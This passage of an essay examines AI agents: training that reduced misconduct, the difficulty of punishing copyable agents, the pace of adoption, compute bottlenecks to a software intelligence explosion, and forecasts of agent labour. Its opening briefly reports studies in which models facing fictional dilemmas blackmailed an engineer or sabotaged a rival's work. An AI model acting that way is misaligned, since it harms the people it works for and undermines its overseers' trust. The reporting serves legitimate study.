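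Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure that Anthropic had found in its older models. In fictional dilemmas, models with a strong goal sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's work. Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data to about 1 percent.

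Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment checks. This broader improvement matters more than the score on the original test, because nobody can list every situation an agent will meet.

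OpenAI researchers obtained similar results by a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's usual practice data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model scored higher than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of its training, and its average across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Even when all the new conversations concerned health, the model cheated less on programming tasks.

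Good conduct can therefore carry over to new situations, but developers do not fully control which lesson a model takes from its training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour can end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they were trained on beforehand. Similarly, two children may learn never to hit anyone, one out of kindness and the other out of fear of being caught, and the difference shows only when no adult is around.

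Trained tendencies also have a weakness that consciences don't, because copies of one model can fail together. If one accountant is willing to overlook a fraud, the colleague who checks her work may not be. If each would overlook it 10 percent of the time and they judge independently, the fraud gets past both 1 percent of the time. If the two checkers are instead copies of one model, with the same individual failure rate and an error correlation of 0.5, it gets past both 5.5 percent of the time. But a developer can test a model on the same temptation ten thousand times before release, which no employer can do with an accountant.

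### Punishing something that can be copied

Punishment deters people because they expect to lose something they care about, such as money, freedom or years of a limited life. Most of these losses either don't affect an artificial agent or affect someone else instead.

| Sanction | Effect on a person | Effect on an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Leaves her with less to spend | Costs the operator money |
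| Imprisonment | Takes years she cannot get back | A stopped copy can resume years later unchanged, and other copies keep running |
| Loss of licence | Ends one person's practice | Can stop every copy, though another model may take over the work |
| Bad reputation | Follows her for years | Attaches to the model or its maker, which can release a new version under a new name |
| Retraining | Slow, and she may resist | Can change every future copy, sometimes with side effects |

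Punishing one copy of a model with fixed weights also doesn't change how the other copies behave unless their developer retrains them or changes their instructions. A human driver, by contrast, may slow down after hearing that her neighbour lost his licence.

Reputation also works differently for artificial agents, partly in their favour. A professional who sees 20 clients a day needs four years to build a record of 20,000 cases, while a thousand copies of one model working at the same rate can do it in a day. Because the copies share the same weights, the record is good evidence about all of them. But a developer may replace the model a few months later, and the old record doesn't show how the new version behaves. In Anthropic's replication, its newer models behaved considerably better than their predecessor, but a later version could just as well behave worse.

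Making owners liable is the simplest substitute for punishing agents. If a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of causing $50,000 of damage to others, the expected damage is $50,000 a day. If the company has to compensate the victims, monitoring that costs $20,000 a day and halves the damage is worthwhile, because it saves the company $25,000 a day. If only one victim in five can trace the damage to the company, the saving falls to $5,000 a day and the company has no financial reason to monitor.

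Liability therefore works best when agents leave records and victims can identify the operator. It fails against an operator with few assets, since a firm worth $1 million loses no more from a billion-dollar accident than from a million-dollar one. Requiring operators to carry insurance, as most countries already do for drivers, would help, because an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to inspect the agents and charge reckless operators more.

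A more radical proposal would give AI systems some legal standing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that if an AI system has its own goals and people can switch it off at will, it would have little to lose by turning against them. If it could own property, make contracts and sue, it could gain more from trading peacefully. The argument depends on how long the system expects to last. If cheating would bring it $10,000 once and honest trade brings $1,000 a month, honest trade earns more only after ten months, and a developer may retire the model before then.

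Copying also complicates legal personhood, because a court would have to decide whether the legal person is one running copy, the weights or all the copies together. If each copy counted separately, one that owed damages could pass its money to another and shut down. Legislators have shown little enthusiasm for making AI a legal person. Utah lets an AI system prescribe acne cream, but in 2024 it passed a law that forbids its government to recognize AI as a legal person.

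### Will institutions keep adoption slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will hold AI back far more than its remaining technical weaknesses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they divide the path from invention to effect into four steps. Developers build a more capable model, someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and organizations and laws change to fit it. A better model directly speeds up only the first of these steps.

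They accept that AI models may keep improving quickly, even by improving themselves, but argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes. Better software design would not remove the obstacles to replacing it.

They also distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which is people using it. OpenAI could offer its "thinking" models to hundreds of millions of users at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1 percent used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Both figures predate the agents of 2026. Agents now process about five times as many tokens as people do on OpenRouter,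 but OpenRouter is a service for software developers, so its data is a poor guide to how much hospitals use agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment probably speeds up diffusion slightly, but their critics think the effect is much larger. A factory owner who wanted electric motors in 1900 had to buy them and rearrange the building, while an office that wants an agent already has computers and an internet connection. Agents can also write some of the software that connects them to a company's old systems, work that used to take a team of programmers months.

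Competition could shorten the delay further. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI systems may speed up their own improvement without speeding up their adoption. The usual reply, suggested by the paper's title, is that an industry can change even if none of its existing companies do, because new firms can drive out old ones, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter described.

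If the established firms in an industry hand over another 3 percent of their work to agents each year, agents will do 15 percent of that work after five years. Now suppose new firms that run almost entirely on agents also start with 1 percent of the market and double their share every year. After five years they will hold 32 percent, and agents will do about 42 percent of the industry's work, even though the established firms adopt agents no faster than before.

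New firms can grow like that in translation or advertising, where nobody needs a licence, but not in medicine or passenger transport, where newcomers need the same permission as everyone else, as Waymo found. How fast agents spread will therefore vary widely between industries, and a single figure for "AI adoption" hides this. Competition may also push governments to relax the rules. Utah offers companies temporary waivers through its AI office, and states that offer none may lose companies.

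*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, but it does not refute the forecast of slow adoption, which matters more for predicting what agents will be doing in 2030.

Criminals face fewer of these delays. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organization to adopt anything. A hospital may need a year to approve an agent that repairs its software, and during that year a thief can already use one to look for flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences, than let governments restrict which models companies may release.

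Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people other than those who would cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic's models, issued three weeks after they published this definition, seems to meet all three criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan also think hostile states can match the best models within months. If so, such an order could delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, which would help mainly if defenders used the time to repair their software.

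## What slows progress when intelligence is plentiful?

Permission is one of several things an agent cannot get just by being smarter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to list the others in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could achieve if nothing went badly wrong. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies can use the internet, order materials and direct experiments. He asks how quickly they would get things done.

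Amodei expects how much artificial agents speed up progress to depend on the task. He rejects the view that they would transform the world within days, because hardware takes time to build and cells take time to grow. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that they would add very little because data and institutions already limit the speed of progress.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. In Amodei's example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. He suggests treating intelligence as an input too, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. It helps a great deal with finding a mathematical proof, which takes little besides thought, but it doesn't shorten the time a cake needs in the oven.

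The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence has a ceiling. Asia Times quotes him calling it a "conversion ratio" and comparing its improvement to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further polishing hardly matters. Chollet accepts that people have not reached that point and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on such a ceiling, because even a mind that kept getting smarter would have to wait for cells to divide.

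### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five factors that either limit what intelligence can achieve or are needed alongside it. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of them.

| Factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Use cell cultures in place of live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories of particles and too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
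| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that pull on one another by gravity | Very little in general, though better instruments help in biology |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | The speed of light, the Landauer limit | None |

The factors overlap. Human metabolism is so complicated that a single experiment rarely isolates one cause, so biologists need more data, and each new experiment takes time. Some human constraints protect patients, while others merely delay treatment, and Amodei thinks clinical trials involve both. An AI system could escape some of these constraints by ignoring the law, but he considers that a danger and leaves it out of his forecast.

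How much the other factors slow progress depends on the time span. In a month, a biologist has to work with the methods she has, but in ten years she may invent one that makes a slow experiment unnecessary. Amodei therefore expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, although physical laws will always limit it.

Amodei's main evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number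 of experiments. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

This evidence probably makes the returns to intelligence look higher than they are. The clue that led to CRISPR is obvious in hindsight, but biologists in the 1980s had thousands of other odd observations that led nowhere, and somebody would have had to test those too. Scientists who make several discoveries also tend to have the best-equipped laboratories.

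Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would mean progress at 100 times the usual rate or more, but the one-year case is harder because some experiments have to follow others. A line of research that needs ten successive rounds of experiments, each lasting six months, takes five years. AI biologists could pursue thousands of such lines at the same time, but could not finish any of them in one year.

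### Thinking faster while the trial runs

By Amdahl's law, if nothing can speed up the work that takes a share s of a project's original time, the project can go at most 1/s times as fast, however quickly the rest gets done.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years. Scientists spend four of them thinking, which includes choosing a target, designing molecules, planning trials and analysing results, and six waiting for cells, animals and patients. This split is only for illustration, and real drugs vary widely. Here s is 0.6, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.67. The table also shows a drug with only two years of waiting.

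| Waiting | Thinking at human speed | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10 years | 6.4 years | 6.04 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 2.4 years | 2.04 years |

If a project includes six years of waiting, speeding up thinking from 10 to 100 times saves about four months, while cutting the wait to two years saves four years. Once thinking is fast, an agent therefore gains more by shortening the wait than by thinking even faster.

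The waiting is partly a consequence of how well drugs work. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely help, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether they help at all. A rule of thumb from statistics supports him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, a trial that compares two groups needs about

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each group, where p is the average share who recover and d is the difference between the groups. If a drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 percent, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If it raises recovery to 80 percent, 40 are enough.

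A better drug can therefore be shown to work in a much shorter trial, but a small trial can miss rare side effects. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 96 percent chance that no one in a group of 40 will have it. A drug against ageing needs years of observation unless biologists find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the result.

Testing and approval can take months even when design takes days, as happened with Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled the vaccine's design two days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorized it that December. Design took less than 1 percent of those eleven months, so doing it instantly would have saved only two days. Amodei says approval took nine months, which is about the time from the first injections in volunteers to authorization, and thinks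 two months would arguably have been enough.

Pfizer's trial of a similar vaccine had more than 43,000 volunteers. Its final analysis had to wait until 170 of them had fallen ill, 162 of whom had received a placebo. Better analysis would not have made people catch the virus sooner, but spending more money to enroll twice as many volunteers would have produced the 170 cases in roughly half the time.

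Money can also pay for several attempts at once. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. A company that tested them one after another, at six years each, would need 60 years on average to find one that works. If it tested ten at once, each would still take six years, but the company would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success by the end. With thirty, the chance would be 96 percent.

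This calculation assumes that the drugs fail independently. If thirty drugs rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, they will all fail. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so they could easily choose thirty such drugs. Better judgement would help more than speed here. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in three, a company would need three attempts on average instead of ten.

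### Systems that defeat prediction

Sometimes more thinking hardly helps even when nobody has to wait. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Anyone who predicts its future has to start from a measurement, which is never perfect, and the error grows as

error after time t = starting error × 2^(t/d)

where d is the time in which the error doubles. The prediction becomes useless once the error is as large as the thing it is meant to predict. Halving the starting error delays that moment by only one doubling time.

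In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar showed that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic. Errors in Earth's position grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres after 100 million years, the distance from Earth to the Sun, so nobody could predict where on its orbit Earth will be. Measuring the position 10,000 times as precisely, to 1.5 millimetres, would extend the forecast to 140 million years, a gain of only 40 percent.

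More chips can reduce errors that come from calculation but not errors in measurement, and even the calculation errors shrink slowly as compute grows. A weather model divides the air into a grid. Halving the grid spacing in two directions quadruples the number of cells and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows eightfold. If the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing, making it ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as much compute. If errors in a thunderstorm forecast double every hour, that thousandfold increase extends the forecast by 3.3 hours, and a millionfold increase extends it by 6.6.

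This is why Amodei expects even extremely powerful AI to predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. The limit applies to detailed predictions, not averages. For example, nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

It also doesn't stop anyone from steering. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used the little fuel left in a spacecraft called ISEE-3 to send it past the Moon several times and on to a comet, which it reached in 1985. They could do so because a small push near the Earth and Moon can grow into a large change of course. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting needs to predict only as far as its next correction, and there fast thinking does help. (People often extend the argument from chaos to elections and wars. Nobody has measured a doubling time for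 those, so the comparison is loose.)

### More AI researchers, the same chips

Forecasters care most about these limits in AI research, because faster progress there could improve the AI systems doing the research. Experts disagree about what to expect, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see today's use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Amodei expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because the other inputs limit progress here too.

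AI systems could improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware, a possibility called a software intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that researchers can't tell by thought alone whether a new training method works. They have to run experiments, which take compute. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may end up waiting for the same experiments.

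Whether they would depends on the elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other. The elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing buyer changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is zero for left and right shoes, because people need one of each, and very large for two nearly identical brands of petrol.

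Economists often use this formula for output:

Y = [a·Kʳ + (1 − a)·Lʳ]^(1/r)

In AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is research effort and a is the weight on compute. The exponent r equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so Lʳ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches a ceiling. The table shows the pace of progress relative to today's if compute stays fixed and a is one half.

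| Elasticity | 1,000 times the research effort | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories. If AI research were similar, unlimited superintelligent researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as today. Progress would then slow again as the easy ideas ran out.

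Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that economic studies of factories reveal much about AI research. These studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

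Estimates over longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to reorganize. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but in ten years it can adopt a different production method. Davidson thinks AI researchers could redesign how they work in days or weeks.

He puts more weight on the ceilings themselves. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and tune every piece of software in the lab, so he finds a ceiling below a tenfold speedup implausible. This rules out elasticities below about 0.77, including the one from factories. But it is a judgement about AI research, so it can't convince a sceptic with the opposite intuition.

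The most specific dispute is over how much computing power experiments need. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the supposedly fixed input grows. A sceptic can reply that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which are also growing. Davidson answers that over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments of near-record size than before, yet progress has not slowed down.

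In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies instead of factories. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, which let them infer the elasticity from how much a company shifts towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers.

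With plain compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute was 2.58. At that value, a company will buy six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves. Research effort and compute would then be good substitutes, and a chip shortage could not stop an intelligence explosion.

They then measured compute by how many experiments of near-record size it could run. Those experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is close enough to zero that measurement error could explain it. At an elasticity of zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress.

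Ordinary statistical error can't explain the gap between the two estimates. They lie on opposite sides of 1 and are far apart relative to their standard errors, which are 0.68 and 0.30 even with an allowance for poor data. The result depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models, which is what Davidson and the sceptics disagree about.

Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second estimate and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but their data only weakly supports this. They had no yearly figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute to all four companies in all years. This comes close to assuming, as they acknowledge, that the number of near-record experiments never changed, which makes an estimate near zero less surprising.

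Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, as the table shows, the ceiling hardly matters at first. A thousandfold increase in research effort gives a pace between 10 and 32 times today's, only a threefold difference. With a millionfold increase, the difference is more than fortyfold. He therefore expects compute to limit progress only late in an explosion, if at all. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the limits on compute, better software alone will do as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

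### Research that has to happen in order

Even with enough chips, many researchers may not find enough different things to do. Trammell, who argued that a hundred Einsteins might think too much alike, has built this limit into a general model of research. Unlike a second identical car factory, which doubles output, a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

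Trammell calls the tools for doing research in parallel "parallelization technology". They include software that coordinates teams of agents and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, the effective amount of research is either the research effort available or the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. In earlier models of automated research, every doubling in the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

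He gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, some steps have to wait for others. In training, each adjustment of the weights builds on the one before, so a run of 100,000 adjustments at five seconds each takes almost six days, and more chips help only if they shorten each adjustment. Second, researchers have to follow different plans and learn from one another's results. Carlini's sixteen coding agents all fixed the same bug until Carlini gave them a way to split up the work.

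A lab can't avoid the problem by testing everything at once. A model with 10 trillion weights, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With today's technology, just storing them would take a structure so large that light would need longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

What happens after AI research is automated depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Suppose each advance gives a lab eight times as many AI researchers but makes the next advance twice as hard.

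- If the lab's tools improve enough to use all eight times as many researchers, the next advance takes a quarter as long as the last. Progress explodes, as it does in the older models.
- If the tools improve enough to use only four times as many, the next advance takes half as long. Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If the tools can use only twice as many, every advance takes as long as the one before. Automation may have made progress faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

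Forecasters can't determine from historical data which case to expect. If algorithms had improved more slowly than the research effort behind them grew, an explosion on a fixed supply of inputs would be impossible in the model. Faster improvement leaves all three cases open, because the number of researchers probably limited past progress more than the ability to coordinate them did. Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain in coordination, since new copies need no training and can share code and results immediately. He also notes that AI systems could speed up research by getting smarter, without growing in number.

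He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Each group would get the same amount of time, because researchers could otherwise mistake a problem that is running out of easy improvements for a team that is too large. Suppose 10 agents cut the training cost by 5 percent, 100 agents by 12 percent and 1,000 agents by 13 percent. Beyond about 100, additional agents would then mostly be repeating one another's work. Researchers could repeat the test with better coordination software to see how far investment can move that point.

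Results from NanoGPT may be too favourable. An agent that changes NanoGPT's code gets a clear score within minutes or hours, while a lab choosing its next major research direction may not find out for a year whether it chose well.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though the company's compute had also grown a great deal. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

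If an agent did as much research in a day as a researcher, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times as much research effort as from its staff alone. With compute fixed and the same equal weights as before, this would make progress 1.8 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.71 and 2.0 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. The two sides in the dispute over compute therefore predict almost the same speed for now, so a lab's overall pace in 2026 can't show which is right.

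An agent also gets less done in a day than a researcher on many tasks. In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

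Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate across all research work may be lower. On the chosen tasks, the rate doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and a change of that size can greatly increase the time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and she needs half an hour to check an agent's attempt and has to do the whole task herself if it failed. At the March rate, using the agent cuts her average time only from 3 hours to 2.8. At the October rate, it cuts the time to 2.1 hours, a saving of almost a third.

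Uneven speedups across tasks limit the overall speedup. Under the same assumptions, agents make monitoring 2.7 times as fast but writing the code for running models only 1.1 times as fast. Someone who had split her time equally between the two would finish her work about 1.5 times as fast and spend most of her remaining hours on the code. OpenAI similarly argues that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still sees people as central to AI development, although some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

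Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Yet on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next ones.

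Both statements can be true. If finding the next improvement becomes 40 percent harder each year and AI makes researchers 40 percent more productive, the lab will progress at the same pace as before, but without AI it would have slowed down. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The statements had different purposes, too. A safety report is meant to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, while an executive explaining a string of successful releases has no reason to play down what his products contribute. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment, but only for the period it covers.

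Progress on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which is compiled outside the labs, has clearly sped up once. The best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, while models without such training have improved by 6 points a year. The best models have improved at a steady rate since then, whereas an intelligence explosion would make the rate keep rising. The speed-up also came before agents were doing much research, so a new training method explains it better than automated research does. Epoch AI adds that the speed-up may be limited to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

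OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its September report describes an unplanned test of how scarce compute already is. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, making up for about 85 percent of the decline. A lab short of ideas would have left more chips idle. However, researchers may have used some of the freed chips for experiments they would not otherwise have thought worth running.

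## How do assumptions about limits change a forecast, and which have held up?

Forecasts of what agents will do in the wider economy depend as much on assumptions about limits as forecasts of AI research do. They tend to go wrong either by assuming that an artificial agent has a person's limits, such as having one mind, being in one place at a time, and needing years of schooling, or by assuming that it has hardly any limits.

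### Too many limits and too few

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post from March, shows how easily a forecast can assume human limits. It estimates that global compute can support 6.8 million "digital employees", or 0.7 percent of the human workforce, which implies a workforce of nearly a billion. That share is negligible only if each digital employee works at human speed, an assumption the post later rejects. It estimates that agents produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so 6.8 million of them could match the output of 68 to 680 million people.

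Forecasts need different speed multipliers for writing and for using desktop software. A factor of 10 is about right for raw writing speed on a busy server, but it is too high for many whole projects. Carlini's compiler-writing agents, for example, averaged less than three times a typist's speed once waiting was included. 01.me predicts that agents will be no faster than people at clicking through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best agent at the time completed 72.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 72.4 percent for people, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

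Assumptions based on human limits can also affect forecasts of growth. Once a developer has trained a model, the number of copies depends on chips and power, whereas the number of doctors can grow only as fast as medical schools train them. A forecaster used to labour statistics may overlook this difference and expect the number of agents to grow by only a few percent a year.

*The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* makes the opposite error by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling tenfold a year, and the hardware used for inference has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The essay concludes that if both trends continue, the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, or 390,000-fold over four years.

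Both trends are real, but the tenfold fall applies to a fixed level of ability, and buyers keep moving to more capable models. The agents in a population that grew 25-fold a year would therefore become more out of date each year. The multiplication also leaves out limits such as the electricity supply and the amount of work that can be done without hands.

### One question, four answers

The forecast below estimates how much human work AI agents could do at the end of 2028, measured in full-time jobs. It covers the agents' capacity, not what anyone will pay them to do.

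Li and Bye estimated that the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, a range with a geometric midpoint of 75 million. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If memory shipments grow at that rate, about 36 percent of Li and Bye's total will have shipped by the end of 2026, enough for 27 million agents using the midpoint. Adding shipments from 2028 would raise the midpoint to 195 million.

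To convert agents into jobs, suppose that 44 percent of the chips run agents, which is the share of compute OpenAI used for inference in 2025. An agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. Then

jobs = agents × 0.44 × 4.2 × output per hour compared with a person

If an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person, today's 27 million agents could do 50 million jobs. The four forecasts start from this estimate.

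If the number of agents rises by about 1 percent a year, like the number of people in work worldwide, agents could do 51 million jobs at the end of 2028. If only compute limits growth, the 195 million agents could do 360 million jobs.

Limits on power lower that figure. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that American data centres could get 64 of the 97 additional gigawatts they need by 2028 if developers build enough generation of their own. Stewart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If new power is split between countries in the same way and all of it goes to AI, the world total is 89 gigawatts. A frontier agent uses 500 to 2,400 watts, with a geometric mean of 1,100. At that rate, 195 million agents would need 215 gigawatts, so only 81 million could run, and they could do 150 million jobs.

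The last limit is physical access. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2020 that about 18 percent of the world's workers could do their jobs from home, a rough proxy for the share of work that needs no one on site. With 3.6 billion people in work, that is about 650 million jobs. Agents with the capacity for 150 million jobs would not run out of such work, so this limit does not change the forecast. Multiplying 150 million by 18 percent would be correct only if owners assigned agents to jobs at random.

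| Limits assumed | Agents running, all chips | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like growth | 28 million | 51 million |
| Compute | 195 million | 360 million |
| Compute and power | 81 million | 150 million |
| Compute, power and physical access | 81 million | 150 million |

Assuming growth in line with compute instead of human-like growth changes the forecast by a factor of seven, and adding a limit on power reduces it by a factor of 2.4. At 25-fold annual growth, today's 50 million jobs would become 31 billion in two years, nearly nine times the number of jobs people hold worldwide.

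The next table starts from the last of the four forecasts and varies one input at a time. The ranges for power come from the same forecast, with and without extra generation. The ranges for growth, remote work and the share of chips are guesses.

| Input | Value used | Range | Jobs at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip shipments | 2.5-fold a year | 2- to 3-fold | 150 million throughout |
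| Share of work that needs no physical access | 18% | 10–40% | 150 million throughout |
| New power for AI | 89 GW | 38–135 GW | 63–230 million |
| Share of chips running agents | 44% | 20–80% | 68–270 million |
| Power per agent | 1,100 W | 2,400–500 W | 68–330 million |
| Output per hour compared with a person | 1 | 1/2.7 to 100 | 56–650 million |

The forecast depends most on the assumed output per hour. The low estimate assumes that all work is like using desktop software, where an agent takes 2.7 times as many steps as a person at the same pace. The high estimate uses 01.me's most favourable figure for writing. Once an agent's hourly output exceeds about 4.3 times a person's, physical access becomes the binding constraint, and faster models would add nothing unless they also had robots or human helpers. Without that constraint, an output of 100 times a person's would give 15 billion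 jobs.

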